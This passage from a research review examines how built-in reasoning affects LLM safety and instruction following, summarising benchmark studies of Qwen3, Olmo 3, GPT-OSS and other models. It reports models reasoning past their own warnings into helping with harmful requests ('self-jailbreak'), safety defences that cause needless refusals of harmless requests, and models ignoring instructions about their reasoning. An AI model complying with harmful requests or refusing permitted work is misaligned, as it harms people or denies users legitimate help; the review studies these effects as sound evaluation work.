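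Reading traces can't show which of the three accounts is right, because all three are consistent with a trace that mentions a danger followed by an answer that ignores it. Running the same weights with and without thinking is a better test.

### Switching thinking on in Qwen3

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four Qwen3 models in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They took 1,200 requests from AILuminate and 436 from SORRY-Bench, two public collections of harmful requests, and generated one reply to each request in each mode. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled an answer unsafe if it gave substantial help with the request.

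Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers at every model size. It rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the model with 0.6 billion parameters (0.6B), from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7B, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4B and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8B.

Missing answers can't explain these increases. With thinking on, at least 98% of requests at each model size received an answer, and the rate excludes the rest. Counting every missing answer as safe would lower the rate only to 19.9% for the 8B model and 51.9% for the 0.6B model, both above the rates with thinking off.

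Latif and colleagues also compared the two modes request by request, using only requests with an answer in both. From the smallest model to the largest, the increases with thinking were 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 percentage points. They used McNemar's test, which ignores requests that got the same label in both modes and checks whether the other labels changed in one direction more often than chance would explain. For the three smaller models, p was below 0.001. For the 8B model it was 0.0535, so if thinking had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in nineteen.

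The 8B gap is about 28 requests out of 1,626, and variation between runs could account for much of it. When the researchers ran one version of Olmo 3, another open model, twice at the same settings, its unsafe rate differed by 0.9 points on SORRY-Bench and 0.6 on AILuminate. The larger increases in the smaller models are much harder to attribute to this variation.

The size of the effect also depends on which judge rates the answers. The table shows the percentage of replies that each of three judges rated unsafe, with thinking off and then on. Llama Guard 2 is a safety classifier from Meta, and the last judge is a model supplied with SORRY-Bench.

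| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5, both sets | Llama Guard 2, AILuminate | SORRY-Bench judge, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1 → 52.8 | 20.1 → 33.3 | 68.8 → 82.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7 → 40.8 | 9.3 → 21.8 | 50.6 → 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4 → 18.9 | 4.3 → 10.1 | 31.3 → 53.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3 → 20.0 | 3.6 → 9.1 | 37.1 → 58.6 |

At 8B, thinking added 1.7 points according to Claude Haiku and 21.5 according to the SORRY-Bench judge. The two columns use different requests, which may explain some of the gap. The judges may also have read different text. In a related test, Latif and colleagues gave the SORRY-Bench judge the raw response to many reworded requests, and a thinking model's raw response would include its trace. If they did the same here, the judge could have counted a reply as unsafe because of a harmful trace, even if the answer was a refusal.

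They measured that possibility separately with Claude Haiku, counting a reply as unsafe if either the trace or the answer contained harmful help. Thinking raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 points, with very small p values at all four sizes. This measure necessarily favours the non-thinking mode, which has no trace to judge. It is reasonable for an open-weight model, whose users can read the trace, but less so for one whose maker hides it.

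Mao and colleagues tested larger Qwen3 models in October 2025, using the same 2,000 WildJailbreak requests and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. With thinking on, the share of harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% at 8B, from 32.3% to 35.6% at 14B and from 30.9% to 41.5% at 32B. The 14B increase is the least certain because it amounts to 66 requests, a little over twice the standard error if the two runs are treated as independent samples.

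With thinking off, the 32B model's rate of harmful answers was already about three quarters of its rate with thinking on, and the 14B model's was about nine tenths. So although most unsafe traces may contain a self-jailbreak, where the model overrides its own warning, in many of those cases the model would probably have helped without thinking. Thinking could still be changing more answers than the totals show if it prevents some harmful ones while causing others.

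### A different result in mid-sized models

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, found that the effect of thinking reversed with model size. To keep the test small but balanced, they chose 1,128 harmful requests spread evenly across six topics and three levels of risk. GPT-4o gave each answer two grades from 0 to 3, one for its risk and one for how practical it would be to carry out. Software checked for standard refusal phrases.

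Thinking raised the risk in Qwen3-0.6B, as it did in Latif and colleagues' experiments. In mid-sized Qwen3 models, however, it lowered the risk, made the answers less practical to carry out and led to more refusals. In the largest model, Qwen3-235B, thinking raised the risk again.

Gao and colleagues suggest that structured reasoning makes a model safer once it is capable enough, but that a very capable model can become too eager to help. They found that Qwen3-235B often treated a malicious goal as a reasonable assumption, which resembles one of the self-jailbreak patterns. But their claim about very large models rests on this one model. The problem is unlikely to come from its mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has the same design and received the best overall safety score of the 19 reasoning models they tested.

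The findings conflict for the sizes in between. Mao and colleagues found increases at 8B, 14B and 32B, and Latif and colleagues found one at 4B and probably another at 8B.

The wording of the requests doesn't seem to be the main reason. Thinking led to more unsafe answers on the ordinary harmful requests in AILuminate and SORRY-Bench as well as on the adversarial ones in WildJailbreak, where a model might reason its way into accepting a disguised request that it would otherwise have refused. The balance of risk levels may matter more. A third of the requests in *SafeRBench* are low-risk, and thinking might help a model find a safe way to answer those. Comparing results with thinking on and off at each risk level would test this.

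The results may also differ because the studies use different measures. An average risk score can fall while the share of harmful answers rises. Suppose a model without thinking answers 100 requests and gives 10 harmful answers, each at risk level 3, with the rest at level 0. Its average score is 0.30. If the same model with thinking gives 20 harmful answers at level 1, the average drops to 0.20, although twice as many answers are harmful. Thinking would then appear to make the model safer by average risk score but less safe by the number of harmful answers.

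Counting refusal phrases can also mislead, since a model can decline in other words or answer a safer version of the question. With thinking on, 70% of Qwen3-8B's replies in *SafeRBench* lacked a standard refusal phrase, but its average risk score was only about 10 out of 100, so many of those replies must have been harmless. If thinking makes a model more likely to use a stock phrase, the measured refusal rate will rise even if the model helps just as often.

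On balance, the evidence so far suggests that thinking makes Qwen3-8B somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests. Ri and colleagues also found a shift in that direction, using 32 replies per request in each mode and the combined verdict of four safety classifiers. Scoring one set of replies with every judge and measure would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

### When the model settles on refusing

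Ri and colleagues looked for the point at which they could predict whether a model would refuse a request. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on thousands of harmful and harmless requests. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers that reflects everything before it. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use the list at the first token of the reasoning trace to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal.

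Given one request that the model refused and one that it answered, the probe scored the refused request higher between 84% and 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on refusals and on other answers, was between 76% and 88%. A similar classifier that saw only the first word of the trace did little better than guessing, so the information was in the model's internal state and not in the text. The information became much easier to read near the end of the prompt, just before the model began to write.

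To see whether the rest of the trace still mattered, the researchers cut traces off at different points and generated eight final replies from each. Let q be the share of those replies that refuse. They averaged the following quantity over the traces:

continuation variance = 4q(1 − q)

The result is 0 if all eight replies agree and 1 if they split evenly. A model that chose by tossing a coin would average 0.875. By 20% of the way through the trace, the average was below 0.2 for every model. A single dissenting reply gives 4 × 1/8 × 7/8 = 0.44, so an average below 0.2 means that all eight replies agreed in more than half of the cases.

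That agreement doesn't prove a reply after the full trace would have been the same. The researchers also compared normal thinking with a zero-length trace, again using the majority verdict from 32 replies. The verdict stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and whether the requests were harmful.

Finally, they looked for places where a trace swung from favouring refusal to favouring help, or the reverse, and found them in 15% to 34% of traces. Most of the swings (71% to 92%) had no statistically significant effect on the answer, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of replies would already have gone the same way. When a swing had a significant effect, the answer nearly always moved in the same direction as the swing.

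This weakens the case that self-jailbreak usually causes harmful answers, since a trace can contain a persuasive argument for helping that doesn't change the decision. But it doesn't show that thinking is harmless. The verdict changed on up to 30% of requests, which is more than enough that it could account for the increases of about 2 to 11 points in the tests with Qwen3. Thinking can make a model less safe even if it leaves most decisions unchanged, provided the changes it does make are mostly towards helping.

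An accurate early prediction may come before the model has finished deciding, because the probe may partly be detecting how dangerous the request looks. That would predict the outcome even if the model went on to weigh the request properly. The comparison with a zero-length trace is stronger evidence than the probe, because it changes the amount of thinking and measures the effect.

### Fewer harmful answers, more needless refusals

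A model can lower its rate of harmful compliance by refusing almost everything. A useful test therefore also includes harmless requests and counts how often the model refuses them (over-refusal).

Ri and colleagues found that thinking didn't make any of their four models both refuse more harmful requests and help with more harmless ones. In Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, it tended to make the model more willing to help with both kinds of request. In GPT-OSS-20B, it tended to make the model refuse more of both. GPT-OSS-20B comes from OpenAI, which developed deliberative alignment, so its training may explain the difference. Even so, the result falls short of the aim of deliberative alignment, which is to make models refuse harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones.

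The researchers then tested nine safety defences for reasoning models. Some add text to the trace while the model is thinking. SafePath, for example, puts a short safety reminder at the start. Others retrain the model. STAR-1 trains it on 1,000 examples of reasoning based on written safety policies, much like deliberative alignment. ThinkSafe trains it on safety reasoning that it generated itself, and RAPO rewards it for matching the amount of safety analysis to the risk of the request. The table gives selected results before and after each defence.

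| Model | Defence | Helped with harmful requests, % | Refused harmless requests, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | STAR-1 | 86.9 → 41.0 | 6.0 → 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe | 86.9 → 30.9 | 6.0 → 44.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | SafePath | 86.9 → 68.2 | 6.0 → 13.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | RAPO | 70.6 → 17.7 | 21.2 → 49.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | SafePath | 70.6 → 30.7 | 21.2 → 49.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | SafePath | 47.3 → 31.9 | 38.5 → 71.9 |
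| GPT-OSS-20B | ThinkSafe | 26.5 → 18.8 | 44.9 → 52.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | STAR-1 | 26.5 → 71.7 | 44.9 → 14.8 |

The starting rates are high because Ri and colleagues chose difficult requests. Qwen3-8B helped with 86.9% of their harmful requests but gave unsafe answers to only 20.0% of those Latif and colleagues used. The harmless requests can't be ordinary questions, since GPT-OSS-20B refused nearly half of them before any defence was applied.

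Most of the defences reduced harmful help but increased needless refusals, and the balance between the two varied. ThinkSafe cut harmful help from Qwen3-8B by 56 points and raised needless refusals by 39, while SafePath cut harmful help from Phi-4-Reasoning by only 15 points and raised needless refusals by 33. STAR-1 had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, possibly because the new examples weakened refusals the model had already learned.

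The defences that add text to the trace also did not make the models deliberate more. In most cases, the traces contained fewer swings between refusing and helping, and fewer swings that affected the answer. A reminder at the start of the trace seems to push the model towards refusal from the beginning, as we would expect if the model mostly sticks to its early direction.

A test with only harmful requests can't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones. Mao and colleagues found that STAR-1 cut Qwen3-8B's harmful answers on SORRY-Bench from 45.5% to 17.3%, but the table shows that the model also refuses many harmless requests. Their own method rewrites the steps in a reasoning trace where the model overrides its initial warning, then retrains the model on the result. It cut Qwen3-32B's harmful answers on SORRY-Bench from 48.2% to 7.3% with almost no loss in mathematics. Their main results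 don't include harmless requests, so they can't show whether the method also made the model refuse too much.

Latif and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by retraining VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, with no reward for refusing a harmless one. The share of unsafe replies fell from 15.4% to 9.9% with thinking still on, and the model solved only one fewer of 200 mathematics problems. So more thinking doesn't have to lead to more harmful help. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to test properly for over-refusal, and the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded both the training and the final test.

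### What carries over to always-thinking models

The Qwen3 results may not apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Those models are much newer, and their makers may have trained them more heavily to refuse.

The closest evidence comes from the zero-length traces, where Ri and colleagues skipped GPT-OSS-20B's thinking stage, much as Ma and colleagues did with a DeepSeek model. The result needs some caution, since a model trained always to think may behave strangely when it can't. Still, it suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the model, because GPT-OSS-20B moved towards refusal and Qwen3-8B towards helping.

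Without access to the trace, a tester may have to use a different model as the comparison, which can be misleading, as Olmo 3 shows. Its Think version and its Instruct version, which doesn't think, started from the same base model but differ in their training data and goals. On AILuminate, Latif and colleagues found that 15.3% of the Think version's answers were unsafe, compared with 9.8% for Instruct. But an earlier training stage of Instruct had a rate of only 4.8%, so further training without any thinking changed the rate by about as much as the gap between the two final versions.

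Comparisons across companies have the same problem, and changing the judge can reverse the order. Claude Haiku judged that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave unsafe answers to 3.4% to 5.5% of SORRY-Bench requests, slightly fewer than Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that doesn't think, at 5.7%. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the rates were 17.0% to 23.2% for the three commercial models and 13.1% for the small model. The researchers also counted GPT-5.5's empty replies and the requests blocked by provider filters as safe, so its low rate is not only due to the model's own refusals.

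For a model that always thinks, comparing effort levels is better because the weights stay the same. A tester could send the same harmful and harmless requests at "low" and "high" and see whether either error rate changes. This would measure the effect of more thinking, but not the difference between thinking and not thinking. If the choice to refuse or help is set within the first fifth of the trace, as it mostly was in the open-weight models, the two levels could give nearly identical results even if removing the trace would change them.

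Developers can still turn off thinking in GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 through the API. Latif and colleagues ran the two Claude models only with adaptive thinking and left GPT-5.5 at its default effort. Rerunning all three with thinking off would extend the same-weights test to large commercial models, which are much closer to the always-thinking models than Qwen3-8B is.

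## Whether thinking makes a model worse at following instructions

Judges often disagree about whether a reply to a harmful request is unsafe, but a program can check many ordinary instructions exactly, for example by counting the words in an answer or searching it for commas. Much of the evidence on thinking and instruction following comes from IFEval, a 2023 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 types, such as a minimum length, a fixed closing phrase or a ban on capital letters.

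### Scoring one prompt with three constraints

One IFEval prompt, which Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, use as an example, asks for a haiku about a yacht and sets three constraints:

- The reply must be entirely in Italian.
- The letter n must appear at least four times.
- The reply must contain no commas.

Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ each equal 1 if the reply meets that constraint and 0 if it doesn't. There are two common ways to combine them:

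per-constraint score = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3

all-or-nothing score = c₁ × c₂ × c₃

An Italian haiku with nine n's and one comma meets two of its three constraints, so it scores 67% by the first measure and 0 by the second. A model that missed one constraint in every such prompt would get the same two scores overall.

The result also depends on which text the program checks. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a haiku that met all three constraints. Li and colleagues still marked it as breaking the rule against commas, because the reasoning before the haiku contained commas. Elsewhere they say they scored only the answers, so it's unclear how many of their other results include this error. Missing answers can cause the opposite error, because an empty reply contains no commas and would pass if the program doesn't test for empty replies.

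### The claim that thinking hurts

Two papers claimed in May 2025 that thinking makes models worse at following instructions. Li and colleagues tested models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 more complicated instructions in which one requirement can depend on another. Each model answered once normally and once with a prompt that told it to think step by step about the constraints before answering. The reasoning prompt lowered the score of every model but one on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench.

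The size of the drop varied widely between models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.6% to 90.2%.

The researchers then went through all 541 IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench by hand, looking for cases where reasoning had changed the result. Reasoning helped models produce a required structure, such as valid JSON, and follow unusual rules about wording. For example, one letter had to end with a phone number and nothing after it, and Claude left off the final full stop only when it had reasoned about the rule first. Reasoning made results worse when a model planned the content but failed to keep to a simple limit, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English explanation in a reply that had to be in another language. Li and colleagues don't report how often each of these happened.

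*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with one, two or three constraints added to each, and tested 23 reasoning models on it. The best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 50.7% of the problems. In the replies of three models sorted by trace length, those with longer traces met the constraints less often.

That pattern is weak evidence that long traces cause models to break instructions, because hard problems also lead to long traces. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73.3% of the GSM8K problems and 18.3% of the AIME problems. Any reply cut off at the 16,384-token output cap before a required closing phrase would fail that constraint. Fu and colleagues don't report how many replies were cut off, but the AIME problems probably had the most.

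They also changed the length directly. Adding "Wait" two to eight times to the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B steadily lowered the share of constraints the model met on the GSM8K problems. They also trained the same model with different limits on the length of its replies. The version limited to about 1,000 tokens met every constraint on 19.1% of the MathIF problems, compared with 14.3% for the version limited to about 8,000. This is better evidence, but it comes from one very small model, and the two versions differ by only 20 problems.

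### Does the model lose track of the instruction?

Both papers suggest this happens because a long trace puts more text between the instruction and the answer, and the model may attend less to the instruction by the time it answers.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that stated a constraint, then averaged the attention those words received while the model wrote its answer. Attention was usually lower after reasoning, and the drop was larger on prompts where reasoning had made the result worse.

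The overall drop in attention doesn't mean much, because attention weights add up to 1 and a trace will normally leave less for the prompt, whether or not this affects the answer. The difference between good and bad cases is more informative, but the published plots cover only two models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers also didn't raise attention to the constraints to see whether compliance improved, as Koh and colleagues did with the end marker.

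One of their own results counts against the explanation. If distance from the instruction were the main problem, longer reasoning should lower scores more. But on IFEval, the length of the reasoning had almost no correlation with its effect on the score (between −0.07 and 0.04) for the three Claude models and DeepSeek-V3.

### Changing only the thinking mode

Telling a model to reason changes the prompt as well as the amount of reasoning. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) kept the prompt the same and switched built-in thinking on and off in five Qwen3 models. Thinking lowered the share of IFEval prompts on which a model met every constraint, but only by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

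Many more prompts changed result than these figures suggest. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B passed about 28 prompts that it had failed with thinking off, and failed about 35 that it had passed. All five models scored lower with thinking on, but by McNemar's test none of the drops is large enough on its own to rule out chance. In four Hunyuan models from Tencent, thinking raised three scores by 1.5 to 3.3 points and left the fourth unchanged.

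Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 types of constraint into three groups according to how thinking affected Qwen3:

- Five "planning" types improved by an average of 5.3 points. They involve counting or organising the whole answer, such as reaching a minimum length or limiting how often a letter appears.
- Nine "precision" types got worse by an average of 8.5 points. A single slip breaks them. They include using only capital letters, avoiding commas, repeating the prompt exactly and ending with a set phrase.
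- The other eleven types showed no consistent change.

Senthil Kumar grouped the instruction types by their Qwen3 results, which guarantees some contrast between the groups in Qwen3. The four Hunyuan models are a fairer test, because Senthil Kumar looked at them only after fixing the groups. In all four, thinking improved the planning types by 10.6 to 20.1 points and worsened the precision types by 5.3 to 9.6 points. This is the best evidence that thinking helps with some instructions and hurts with others.

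It also conflicts with part of the hand-checked evidence. Li and colleagues say reasoning helps models put a reply in quotation marks and leave off final punctuation, but quotation marks and fixed endings are among the instruction types that got worse in Qwen3.

Planning in the trace doesn't guarantee that the answer follows the plan. One prompt asked for a staff evaluation form that used the letter i fewer than six times. Qwen3-4B counted the letter in its planned headings, settled on a total of five and wrote that total at the end of its answer, although the answer used the letter 69 times.

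Longer answers account for much of the loss in precision. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2, while the gain in planning stayed between 3.6 and 4.7 points. Thinking had little effect on the length of a typical answer but made a few answers much longer.

Some of those long answers may have been unfinished traces. The scoring software removed the text between the opening and closing markers, so if a trace had no closing marker, the software could have kept it and scored it as the answer. Such a trace would be long and full of commas and capital letters. Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding, which may encourage endless traces in small Qwen models, and does not report how many replies reached the cap.

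### Can a failure be reversed?

Senthil Kumar also tried activation patching, which copies a model's internal states from one run into another. The test used prompts that had passed in one mode and failed in the other. It worked as follows:

1. The software saved the output of one component in one layer while the model read the prompt in the mode that had passed.
2. It put that output into the same place in the mode that had failed.
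3. The model wrote a new reply, and the software checked the constraint again.

For 51.9% of the 156 precision failures and 30.5% of the 59 planning failures, at least one patch reversed the failure. Senthil Kumar takes this as a sign that the information needed for precision is often available before the model starts to write, while planning gains depend more on the trace.

This interpretation has a problem. Qwen3 processes text from left to right, so later text can't affect its internal states at earlier positions. The two modes have the same prompt and differ only in the empty thinking block that follows it when thinking is off. The patches covered only the positions that both runs shared, so the copied states should have been identical to the ones they replaced, apart from rounding errors.

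Rounding errors can still lead a model to choose different words. The reversals may mostly show how often a second attempt succeeds, which would explain why the choice of layer or component to patch made almost no difference. Copying a run's states back into the same run would test this. If many failures still disappeared, some of the prompts whose results differed between modes would probably also have differed between two runs in the same mode.

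### Why the results differ

The table shows how much the estimated effect of thinking depends on what else changes with it. Li and colleagues gave credit for each constraint a model met and forgave small formatting differences, while the other two papers required a model to meet every constraint, so changes in score are easier to compare across the papers than the scores themselves.

| Model or models | What changed | IFEval score, % | Source |
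|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Prompt asked for reasoning | 75.2 → 59.0 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Built-in thinking turned on | 90.6 → 90.2 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → s1-32B | Further training, and thinking | 81.0 → 58.0 | Fu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Further training, and thinking | 90.4 → 78.7 | Fu and colleagues |
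| Qwen3-32B | Built-in thinking turned on | 76.2 → 73.9 | Senthil Kumar |
| Hunyuan-A13B | Built-in thinking turned on | 71.0 → 72.5 | Senthil Kumar |

The largest drops in instruction following appear in comparisons between models with different weights. Training a model on reasoning examples can weaken its instruction following even if thinking itself does little harm. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning traces and then with reinforcement learning, its average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 32.8%. But the share of MathIF problems on which it met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 7.6%.

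A prompt that asks for reasoning can also harm instruction following more than built-in thinking does. Llama-3-8B had no special training to keep its reasoning apart from its answer, so the two may be harder for both the model and the scoring software to separate.

The type of task matters too. A MathIF constraint such as "use only capital letters" applies to a written solution, so the model has to obey it while doing mathematics. The constraints can also lower the model's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 52.9% of the problems without constraints and 31.7% with them.

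Thinking helps models follow some instructions. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested Qwen models on prompts with conflicting instructions and a rule for which should take priority. With thinking on, the models followed the rule more often at nine of the twelve sizes. For the Qwen3.5 models, the benefit held at six of seven sizes even when every cut-off or unusable reply counted as a failure. The thinking and non-thinking modes used different sampling settings, so thinking may not account for the whole difference.

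### Remedies and their cost

Fu and colleagues repeated the constraints at the end of the trace, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then met every constraint on 59.3% of the problems, up from 43.8%, but the share it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B met only about one percentage point more of the constraints, and the share of problems it solved fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

The gain in Qwen3-32B fits the idea that distance from the instruction matters. But repeating the constraints might help anywhere in the trace, and repeating them at the start would have tested that. Like budget forcing, this remedy requires control over the trace.

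Li and colleagues tried four other remedies. The most reliable used a separate classifier, trained for each model, to decide whether a prompt needed reasoning. It raised Llama-3-8B's IFEval score from 59.0% to 69.7%, but the model scored 75.2% without reasoning. For ten of the thirteen models in their IFEval results, never asking for reasoning worked better than using the classifier, but that isn't an option with a model that always thinks.

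Asking the model to check its answer against each constraint and revise it could be done with any model, but it requires a second call. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's IFEval score from 90.2% to 92.1%, slightly above its score without reasoning, but it lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench. The other two remedies, adding worked examples to the prompt and letting the model decide whether to reason, had mixed results on IFEval.

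### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user may also want to control the trace, for example to read it in their own language or to keep it short. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models on 300 questions, each with an instruction that applied either to the trace or to the answer. On average, the models followed 57.3% of the instructions about the answer and 15.6% of those about the trace.

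The models did best when told which language to reason in. DeepSeek-R1 always complied, and every model complied more than 27% of the time, though one of the seven languages was English, which a model could use without following the instruction. No model wrote its trace in JSON or all in capital letters when asked. A model would meet the word limit about 20% of the time even if the instruction had no effect, so the average compliance rate of 15.6% may overstate how much control the instructions gave.

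Training GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning traces that followed instructions helped a little. Kwon and colleagues found that it raised the model's compliance in its traces from 11% to 27%.

Models can also follow an instruction about their thinking in the answer instead. In *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), researchers told models to begin their thinking with the sentence "I am a large language model." Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so on slightly more than half of 198 science questions, and no other model did so more often. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B tended to put the sentence at the start of the answer.

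An instruction not to reason at all is even harder to enforce. Claude Fable 5.2 often thinks even when told not to, and models with thinking turned off can still reason in the visible answer. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking off or at its lowest setting. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged whether the text around each answer contained a step of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of replies in which it found one.

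| Type of question | No extra instruction | Told to answer without any reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7 | 62.0 |

Only the last column measures disobedience, since nobody had told the models to avoid reasoning in the other condition. Thinking could be turned off completely in five of the models. On the mathematics questions, the instruction to avoid reasoning raised these models' share of answer-only replies from almost none to about 40% and lowered their accuracy by about 15 points.

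The form of a question affects whether the model gives only an answer, even when the problem stays the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in other forms and gave them to Qwen3-32B, again with thinking off. The model gave an answer and nothing else for 62.5% of the questions when it had to confirm or reject a proposed solution, 10.5% when it had to choose from a list, and none when it had to produce the number.

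None of these studies tested a 2026 model that always thinks. Kwon and colleagues left out commercial models because the companies didn't release the models' reasoning traces. Outsiders could still check whether these models' answers follow instructions, because IFEval needs only the visible text.

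## How to compare always-thinking models with models that do not think

A tester can score an always-thinking model's answers but can't directly measure how much of the score comes from thinking, because the same model can't answer without it. Every comparison therefore needs a substitute for the model's score without thinking, and the choice of substitute determines what the comparison measures. The result also depends on how the tester scores requests that got no answer.

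### Keeping the weights the same

On the strictest view, only comparing the same weights with and without thinking can isolate the effect of thinking, so claims about that effect must leave out any model that can't run without it. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) followed this rule in *ReasonLab*. They gave 13 models up to ten sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and physics, and ran some of the models with several thinking budgets. The low budget was 1,024 tokens and the medium budget was 8,192, with another 4,096 tokens for the answer.

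They used the logged token counts to check whether the models stopped reasoning when asked not to reason. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 used no reasoning tokens on any question. GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of the questions, using an average of 1,369 tokens when it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro has no setting to turn reasoning off. They therefore left GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro out of their claims about turning thinking on.

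GPT-5.4 scored 61.20% with no thinking and 73.94% with the medium thinking budget, a gain of 12.74 points. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.10 points, from about 68.1% to 70.2%. Claude's results cover 3,569 questions and GPT-5.4's cover 4,348, but that probably can't explain why GPT-5.4 gained about six times as much.

Excluding GPT-5 under the strict rule avoids a wrong estimate of the size of the effect, but it also discards good evidence that thinking helps. GPT-5 gained 16.86 points, more than either of the models that passed the check, even though it had already reasoned on some questions in the "off" condition. If thinking helped on those questions too, the full effect was even larger.

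Even when the weights are the same, a tester has to decide whether the model may write out its working with thinking off. In their basic prompt, Preet and colleagues asked for only the answer letter, so GPT-5.4 could not work through the question in its visible answer. Prompts that asked for visible working raised accuracy by 3.92 to 4.69 points in eight other models that they ran without reasoning. Such a prompt might also have closed part of GPT-5.4's 12.74-point gap with thinking still off.

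Raising the budget eightfold, from low to medium, made much less difference. It added 0.48 points for GPT-5, 0.57 for GPT-5.4, 2.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models used only 7% to 20% of the medium budget.

These figures show that comparing effort levels may not reveal how much an always-thinking model gains from thinking. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the same with the low budget as with no thinking, so comparing low with medium would have captured its whole gain. For GPT-5.4, the same comparison would have captured less than a twentieth of the gain. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking can't be turned off, a tester can't tell whether its 2.02 points are most of its gain from thinking or a small fraction.

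### Using a sibling model

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether thinking makes models less prone to biases known from human psychology, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. The study compared thinking models with their siblings, which are models from the same family that answer without a reasoning trace. Each of 30 short decision problems came in two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the choice. The score was how far that detail moved the model's choice, from 0 for no movement to 1 for the full length of the answer scale.

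Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could run with thinking off. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 could not, so Kraishan compared them with two non-thinking models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. All four thinking models were slightly more biased than their non-thinking counterparts, by an average of 0.031. The 95% confidence interval (−0.010 to 0.074) includes zero, so there may be no real difference.

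The problem with siblings is that their weights differ. Let T(on) be the thinking model's score, T(off) the score it would get without thinking, and S the sibling's score. Then:

T(on) − S = [T(on) − T(off)] + [T(off) − S]

The first bracket is the effect of thinking and the second is the effect of different weights. Nobody can measure T(off) for an always-thinking model, so the tester sees only the total. Kraishan acknowledges this and treats the Claude and OpenAI comparisons as the cleaner evidence. The second bracket can be large, as it was when Olmo 3 was trained further.

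A total near zero is also hard to interpret. The estimates from the sibling pairs were 0.026 for DeepSeek and 0.015 for Qwen. Thinking may have had little effect on those models, or it may have had an effect that the difference in weights cancelled out. A sibling comparison is more useful to a customer choosing between the two models who doesn't care what causes the difference.

Kraishan also recorded how many reasoning tokens each request used. The table gives the averages for each requested budget.

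| Model | 0 requested | 1,024 requested | 4,096 requested | 8,192 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking version | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |

All the requests went through OpenRouter, which converts a thinking budget into an effort level for OpenAI's models. The three positive budgets therefore produced the same amount of thinking in GPT-5.1, so a constant bias across them would not have shown whether more thinking helps. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token budget in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%, and both kept thinking when the budget was zero. Kraishan excluded the zero-budget replies from these two models, which would otherwise have been mislabeled as results without thinking.

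### Using the best model that does not think

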